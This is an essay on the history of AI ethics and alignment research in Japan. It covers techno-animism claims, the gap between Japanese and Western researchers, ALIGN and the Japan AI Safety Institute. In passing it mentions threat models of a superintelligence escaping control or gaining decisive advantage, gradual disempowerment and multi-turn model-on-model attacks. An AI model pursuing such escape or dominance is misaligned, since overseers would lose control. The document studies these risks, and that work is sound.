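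Nishigaki is much more convincing about responsibility. If a hospital's AI makes a wrong diagnosis, nobody can usefully punish the AI, and the people who chose to rely on it may try to blame it. He feared that a small elite would present an AI's output as an oracle and escape responsibility for the results. This is also a good objection to Article 9, because a company might gladly blame an AI that has duties of its own. In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology*, Nishigaki (2019) warned that trusting too much in AI's autonomy could lead to an oppressive society that treats people as mechanical data.

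He traced Western hopes for superintelligence to Judaeo-Christian monotheism, with its belief in a creator and in salvation. WBAI's enthusiasm for AGI in Japan fits this explanation poorly.

### Does animism explain Japanese attitudes?

Others have used religion to explain Japanese attitudes to robots. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that people of different countries had more in common than not, but that the traditional belief that spirits dwell in all things had blurred the boundary between humans, other living things and robots. He thought this was why Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon live alongside people in Japanese cartoons. Scholars often call this attitude "techno-animism". Gal connected Article 9 with Asimov's laws and with the robot laws in *Astro Boy*, which Asimov had influenced.

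In *日本人とロボット* (2021), the philosopher Makoto Kureha separates two claims that people usually treat as one: that Japanese people think objects can have souls, and that they feel friendly towards robots. There is some evidence for the first. In one survey, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In another, Japanese students were more likely than American ones to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

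The evidence for special friendliness is much weaker. Kureha describes four comparisons:

- Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed people in seven countries online. Americans had the most positive attitude to robots, and the Japanese were less positive than expected.
- Nomura and colleagues (2008) compared students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. The Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots, while the Japanese had no strong image either way.
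- MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared university teachers in Japan and the United States. The Japanese said they were more positive, but a test of automatic associations found no difference.
- Haring and colleagues (2014) found Japanese and European students equally positive, although the Japanese had a stronger liking for humanoid robots.

Three of these four surveys covered only students or university staff. All four were about robots, and a person can like robots but still fear superintelligence. The surveys are still better evidence than anecdotes, and they give little support to the idea that Japan is uniquely fond of robots.

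People can believe that a thing has a soul and still treat it badly. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls sometimes curse their owners. Kureha also cites a study of children who abused a robot even though they saw it as more like a person than a machine.

The anthropologist Fabio Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning what outsiders think Japanese people think. In the early 1980s, factories held ceremonies to consecrate their new robots, but the ceremonies stopped as robots became common, which would be odd if workers had believed that every robot was sacred. Gygi also notes that foreign writers in the 1980s used industrial robots as a metaphor for the supposedly rule-bound Japanese, and that thirty years later commentators and officials were portraying them as friendly animists. He connects the newer image with the government's efforts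 to brand the country.

When the historian Yulia Frumer interviewed Japanese roboticists, they dismissed the Shinto explanation as populist nonsense, though they often referred to Buddhist ideas. Frumer argues that the roboticists studied which features of a robot frightened people, removed those features, and added ones that their society valued. If she is right, people may like Japanese robots because engineers worked hard to make them likeable.

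Robot fiction is a more plausible influence, at least on individuals. Gygi cites reports that many Japanese roboticists kept figures of Astro Boy in their offices and took inspiration from science fiction. Matsuo cited both Astro Boy and Asimov when discussing the JSAI code, so the fiction behind Article 9 was partly American.

The three experts interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* disagreed about how much culture mattered, as the conflicting explanations of the term "AI network society" show. If animism had shaped official thinking, the idea of AI as a member of society should have appealed to the government, but its advisers dropped it.

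## Why the two communities had little influence on each other

Japanese researchers and officials borrowed much from English-language work on AI, but English-speaking researchers borrowed far less from Japanese work, and few people in Japan took up technical research on alignment. People who know both communities have blamed language, funding, culture, politics, Japan's distance from the leading laboratories, and indifference abroad. Funding and indifference seem to explain the most, but what happened after 2019 suggests that funding does little for alignment research unless it reaches people who want to do it.

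### How much influence there was

The government's principles show the borrowing most clearly. They drew on the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, and *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* traces them "almost exclusively" to European and American ethics. In work on superintelligence, Takahashi took the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, written in English two years earlier, also took the term from Bostrom, so the shared vocabulary doesn't show that the two papers influenced each other.

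In 2021 Ema and colleagues introduced Japanese readers to AI ethics work abroad. Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI, who had co-written the report on the 2017 race workshop, wrote one of the essays, and Ema wrote a commentary on lessons for Japan. Japanese researchers had also commented on the IEEE's report in 2017, but according to JSAI, more than 150 people around the world had already contributed to it.

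Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between the Japanese papers and the main English-language ones, so the size of the gap is a matter of judgement. English-language editors reprinted Yamakawa's 2019 model, two surveys listed WBAI, and Russell wrote a paper with Doya and Ema. So some English-speaking researchers knew of the Japanese work, but this doesn't show that it changed their own research.

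Takahashi's ecosystem scenario resembles the later idea of gradual disempowerment, but there is only weak evidence that the later idea borrowed from it. Takahashi's paper came out in English in February 2023. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the best-known paper on gradual disempowerment in 2025, was due to speak in Tokyo the next month, according to the Japan AI Alignment Conference's *Event details*. His listed talk was on a theory of agency.

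The clearest Japanese influence on alignment research came from Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician outside these groups. His singular learning theory, which Yusuke Hayashi reviewed in *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025), deals with models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. The theory measures a model's effective complexity with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. If V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the best possible, then V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small.

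For example, if a model with two parameters, x and y, has error x² + y², the settings with an error below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error is only x², and y can be anything from 0 to 1, the area is 2√ε and λ is ½. The second model is effectively simpler, although it has as many parameters. Alignment researchers, including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, use measurements of λ to detect when a network picks up a new structure during training. The theory's Japanese origin didn't stop them from adopting it, because Watanabe had published a book on it in English in 2009 and they had a use for it.

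### Language

If language was the main barrier, work in English should have spread much further than work in Japanese, and some of it did. The communications ministry published its guidelines in English, which Wright calls somewhat unusual, and Japanese delegates presented them at the OECD, the G7 and the G20. By contrast, Takahashi's analysis did not appear in English for more than four years, and much of the singularity series in JSAI's journal was in Japanese.

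Yamakawa's long interview and his 2019 model were in English from the start, yet there is little sign that they affected alignment research. Language also didn't keep JSAI's ethics committee from reading Bostrom and Amodei. It can explain why ideas reached Japan more easily than they left it, and why some took years to leave, but not why so few people in Japan worked on ideas they had already read about.

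The word "alignment" also translates badly into Japanese. In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Kanai's company Araya held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. According to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, everyone there spoke English, though not all comfortably, and participants spent a lot of time on this translation problem, which made it harder to grasp what a "misaligned" AI would be. The first introductory course on alignment in Japanese was not due to start until July 2024, ten years after *Superintelligence*, according to Takahashi's *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024).

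### Paid researchers and part-time committees

English-language safety research had institutes and grants that paid people to work on alignment, while the members of JSAI's ethics committee and the leaders of WBAI had other jobs. People with other jobs can write a code of ethics, organise a conference or publish an occasional paper, but they will struggle to work on one technical problem for years. The Japanese record largely fits this pattern, with one detailed analysis by Takahashi of whether an AI could dominate and one model of AI peacekeeping by Yamakawa.

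Japan had ample research money, however. In 2019 the government launched its Moonshot programme with 100 billion yen (about $700 million), roughly a hundred times the total of the Future of Life Institute's first grants. The programme's first goal was to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time" by 2050, partly through robotic and virtual avatars. The government could also have funded a few dozen alignment researchers. The lack of paid posts is a good explanation of what happened, but it doesn't explain why nobody created the posts.

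### Culture and the definition of the problem

Conjecture's organisers thought that Japanese participants started from different assumptions. In their review, they describe Japan as optimistic about technology and suggest that ideas from Buddhism and Shinto lead people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and "aligned by default". As an example, they quote a senior RIKEN researcher who said that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but living alongside one seemed possible.

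The example doesn't fit the cultural explanation very well. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can't be controlled is hardly complacent, and may want to live alongside it only for lack of a better option, as in Yamakawa's work on symbiosis. A deep cultural belief should also be hard to change in a weekend, yet most participants expressed urgency and concern about alignment when the organisers surveyed them afterwards. They had chosen to attend and were answering their hosts, so the survey is weak evidence about Japan in general, but it suggests that some Japanese researchers had not heard the argument before.

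Yamakawa has listed reasons why Japan tends to be passive about existential risk from AI, some of which fit the historical record better than others.

| Yamakawa's reason | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| People hope to coexist with AI, because of polytheism and friendly robots in anime | Weakly: surveys find no special Japanese fondness for robots |
| People guess what their superiors want and keep quiet (*sontaku*) | Partly: Hori was "not so brave" as to tell the ministry's committee it was meaningless, but JSAI's panel argued openly |
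| People prefer specific situations to abstract arguments | Well for the Cabinet Office's case studies, badly for Takahashi and Yamakawa |
| Flexible regulation delays action on long-term risks | Well for the government |
| People don't realise that AGI is feasible | Well for the Cabinet Office's experts, badly for WBAI |
| The risks are too big to seem real | Unclear, and probably true everywhere |
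| The debate is mostly in English | Partly: it explains delays |
| Other countries expect little from Japan | Fairly well |

The way Japan organised research ethics offers a more specific explanation. Wright, drawing on work by Mikami and colleagues, argues that ELSI in Japan is separate from research, with scholars addressing ethical questions after engineers have built something. Under that arrangement, ethicists study the effects of an AI while engineers try to make it work, and no one is responsible for making its goals safe. In *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, Okamoto observes that Japanese legal scholars had not counted alignment as part of their field either. He argues that they should, because alignment involves values, which science and engineering can't settle by themselves.

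This explanation fits the record well, but alignment did not clearly belong to any academic discipline in the US or Britain either. Donors in both countries funded institutes outside the usual disciplines.

### Agreement abroad and growth at home

The Cabinet Office's council dropped the ban on military AI and left AGI out of its principles, as would be expected of officials who wanted foreign governments to accept those principles and so avoided anything contentious. Officials also spent on industry, as would be expected if they wanted growth. The national AI strategy of June 2019 had four aims: to train people, lead in the industrial use of AI, build a diverse and sustainable society, and lead international networks for research and education. Research on controlling advanced AI was not among them.

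The government does act on risks it recognises. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* notes that Japan uses soft law but also amends the binding laws of particular sectors when it needs to. However, the risk of a superintelligence escaping control does not fall within any particular sector.

Official priorities explain what the documents covered much better than they explain what researchers chose to study. The government did not stop professors, companies or WBAI from studying alignment. Some of the communications ministry's own advisers even gave them a reason to study it, because they doubted that people could control future AI.

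### Distance from the leading laboratories

Hayashi, a director of a Japanese alignment group, gave a blunter explanation in his 2025 slides. He wrote that AGI development happens only around San Francisco or in Beijing and Shanghai, and that Japan is "not even on the track". In his view, only companies and governments trying to build AGI take alignment seriously.

Alignment research in the 2010s often took place outside AGI projects, contrary to what this explanation implies. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Cambridge centres and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were not building AGI. WBAI was trying to build it but did little technical work on alignment. Much of the research at the time also needed only mathematics and thought experiments, so people could do it as easily in Tokyo as in Berkeley.

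The explanation is more convincing for the 2020s, when researchers wanted to study the most capable models and the companies that owned them were mostly American. Even so, Hayashi thought outsiders could contribute without knowing a model's internal structure. OpenAI had invited outside researchers to test o3 before release, and he noted that the safety risks the company considered had come from the work of outside organisations. Japan has also gained better access to the companies. The government's AI safety institute, J-AISI, lists cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026 on its page *活動(International)*.

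### Indifference abroad

English-speaking researchers had some interest in Japan. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Yamakawa at length, and the visitors of October 2017 wanted to continue the exchange. But this interest rarely led to a grant or a job, and the 2023 conference shows that there was little of it among technical researchers.

*Japan AI Alignment Conference*, Conjecture's announcement of the event, said it would introduce Japanese researchers to the problem of controlling AI and expose Western researchers to different ideas about safety. The organisers invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere. Some declined because of their schedules or the travel, and others because they weren't interested. Attendance was 21 people from the West and 27 from Japan, with 17 more online. A RIKEN event on the same weekend kept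 some Japanese researchers away, so unlucky scheduling may explain part of the poor contact between the communities.

Nearly all the Japanese participants who answered the survey said they knew more about alignment after the event. Western participants tended to find it less useful, and one found it no use at all. The organisers thought that people who already knew the subject had probably made no progress in their research ideas. Yamakawa and Kanai were due to give talks on digital life and consciousness, but in their review the organisers mostly treat Japanese ideas about AI as a barrier to explaining alignment, and write very little about what the visitors learned from those ideas.

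Indifference to Japanese research can also sustain itself. A funder who believes that a few laboratories in California will determine how AI turns out has little reason to fund a researcher in Tokyo. Without funding, that researcher publishes little, which gives the next funder even less reason to consider Japan. Yamakawa's point about low expectations describes the same cycle.

### New groups with few salaries

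According to Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (2026), safety gatherings in Japan began in 2018 and became regular after AI Safety Tokyo (AI Safety 東京) started in January 2023. The group is based in Shibuya and mainly runs a seminar on the safety literature. Its listed members include a technology lawyer, a physicist, and software engineers at Google and Amazon, and most appear to have other jobs.

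The 2023 conference led participants to set up a Slack channel, which soon had nearly 150 members, and led Araya to hire at least one person to work on alignment full-time. Conjecture was unsure whether this would lead to valuable research or only to a few bright people chatting about alignment.

Several people who had worked on advanced AI in the 2010s later formed the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN). Takahashi chairs it, Kanai co-founded it, and Yamakawa and Hayashi are directors. Its founding date is uncertain. In slides dated 30 June 2024, Takahashi gave it as September 2024, although ALIGN already had about 100 active members and was running webinars. The year may be a mistake for an earlier one, since the slides also list the Future of Life Institute as founded in 2024 instead of 2014. Or the date may refer to a formal launch, since the slides announce a "flagship event" for 9 September.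 Kadoi, a supporter, later described a symposium to celebrate ALIGN's establishment, at which people from industry, government and universities said they wanted to work together.

In the same slides, Takahashi judged that Japanese researchers had "only a minor presence" in alignment and that Japan had paid relatively little attention to AI's long-term risks. He called this a missed opportunity, because Japan has many researchers and is the only Asian country in the G7. He was well placed to know, although he was also making the case for his new organisation, ALIGN. Over the next year and a half, ALIGN aimed to make alignment a normal part of public debate, research and policy in Japan.

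Takahashi also wanted to widen what counts as alignment. He divided the field into four areas: aligning today's AI with its developers and users, controlling more capable AI in future, building a harmonious society of people and current AI, and building such a society once AGI exists. The first two concern the AI itself and the last two concern society. ALIGN's projects covered both, including work that used Watanabe's theory to study language models and research on whether a society of humans, AIs and superintelligences could be stable. Japanese researchers could therefore take up the alignment problem as discussed in English-language research and keep their interest in relations among many agents. In January 2026, Yamakawa started a chapter within ALIGN for the work on society, which he announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026).

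Alignment also gradually reached Japan's mainstream AI community. ALIGN ran a contest with JSAI for scenarios about superintelligence. At JSAI's 2024 conference, Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi presented a programming language meant to let developers state an AI's goals and ethics clearly (*AI alignment language*, 2024). By June 2025 ALIGN had more than 290 community members, and Koskinen counted about 80 safety events in Japan in the year before his 2026 post.

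Very few of these people were paid for this work. Koskinen estimates that Japan's safety groups, apart from the government's institute, employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. Shiba AI Lab has about 35 researchers and almost no budget, but it has presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. AI Safety Tokyo hosted an annual technical conference in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 one took place in Oxford. Koskinen saw the move as a compliment to the conference and a sign that there wasn't enough money to keep it in Tokyo.

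### The government institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which the government opened in February 2024, is the best test of whether money was the main obstacle. J-AISI (2025) credited both Japan's Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort on advanced AI, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. A year later, J-AISI (2026) mentioned only the Hiroshima process. The slide may simply have lacked space, but the omission fits Wright's view that officials like to present Japan as a leader.

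Koskinen reports that the institute's supplementary budget rose from 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) to 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in a year. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, and the prime minister wanted it to grow to about 200.

J-AISI's idea of safety is close to that of the Cabinet Office in 2019. It defines AI safety as a "human-centric" state with safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It considers physical, psychological and economic risks from the use of AI. J-AISI (2025) lists 20 projects by its partner institutes, which cover standards, data quality, fact-checking, misinformation and fairness. None of the titles mentions loss of control or AI systems that deceive people.

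Some of this work is useful. One project produced 1,800 questions and model answers for training and testing language models in Japanese, including questions about a common telephone scam in which the caller pretends to be a relative. A model could pass an English safety test and still help with that scam. Another project uses one language model to attack another over several turns of conversation, as alignment researchers also do. Sekine (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, describes a safety benchmark that about 60 people began building in autumn 2025, partly because developers can't be trusted to evaluate their own models. The institute took over the benchmark in the 2026 financial year.

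But the money did not create a Japanese alignment field. According to Koskinen, the institute gives no grants and has published no evaluations of the most capable models. He blames politicians who know little about AI and the economy ministry's wish to attract investment. He also complains that many of the institute's leaders keep their jobs at large companies. According to J-AISI's own slides, its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of an insurance group. The government's wish for economic growth, which explained the 2019 documents fairly well, seems to explain the institute too.

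### Money or something deeper?

Koskinen thinks the independent groups need about $2.1 million for 2027, less than 4% of the institute's $56 million. He estimates that employing a mid-career researcher in Japan costs around $60,000 a year, compared with $105,000 to $140,000 for an entry-level one in the US. At those rates, $2.1 million would pay for 35 mid-career researchers in Japan or 15 to 20 entry-level ones in the US for a year.

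Koskinen hopes to go further and raise the number of full-time staff from 2.5 to 44. That would leave about $51,000 for each new job, so either some people would earn less than a mid-career researcher or the groups would need more money. Koskinen directs AI Safety Tokyo, which would benefit, and describes himself as an interested party.

Funding is scarce partly because too few people apply for it. Koskinen says that getting a grant from a Western source can take 50 to 200 hours, and that some people don't know such grants exist or can't legally receive them. But people close to him submitted 20 to 25 applications in 2026 and won only tiny sums for hiring venues. He knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did safety research for six months and then left the field because nobody would pay them. He proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders on everyone's behalf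 and pass the money on. If 20 people each wanted to apply to five funders, this would reduce the total number of applications from 100 to 25.

An engineer at a Tokyo start-up replied in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* (2026) that Japan has no strategy for the field, and that without one money "won't change anything at all". The engineer compared Japan with other countries that lack leading laboratories. Singapore has specialised in checking and testing AI systems, and the safety research organisation FAR.AI opened its first foreign office there in July 2026. South Korea's institute tests every model in a national competition every six months. A volunteer-led movement in the Philippines has advised parliament on an AI bill. The engineer complained that J-AISI doesn't even appear on panels at the main events, so a talented researcher can't tell what problems Japan wants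 to solve.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that Japan was bound to be irrelevant because it was far from the laboratories. They are weaker evidence that strategy has to come before money, because Singapore had both, and the engineer admits that its strategy may not be why FAR.AI came. The claim that money would change nothing also goes too far, because Shiba AI Lab's researchers already know what they want to study and would presumably do more of it with funding.

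Koskinen and the engineer disagree less than their titles suggest. Koskinen also describes the institute as well funded but lacking direction, and the engineer's complaints are mostly about the institute and the ministries. The independent groups are short of money, while the government has money but no plan for using it. The engineer's employer is working on one part of such a plan under a contract with J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to build a system for testing the most capable models.

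Koskinen and the engineer differ more on public awareness. Koskinen says that Japanese politicians and the public have hardly heard of existential risk from AI, which would mean that ALIGN did not achieve its aim. The engineer cites a major newspaper's front-page coverage of an AI incident in 2026, which explained the incident using plans from *AI 2040*, an English-language scenario about advanced AI. One front page is weak evidence of what the public knows, but at least some Japanese journalists were by then reading the English-language literature soon after it appeared.
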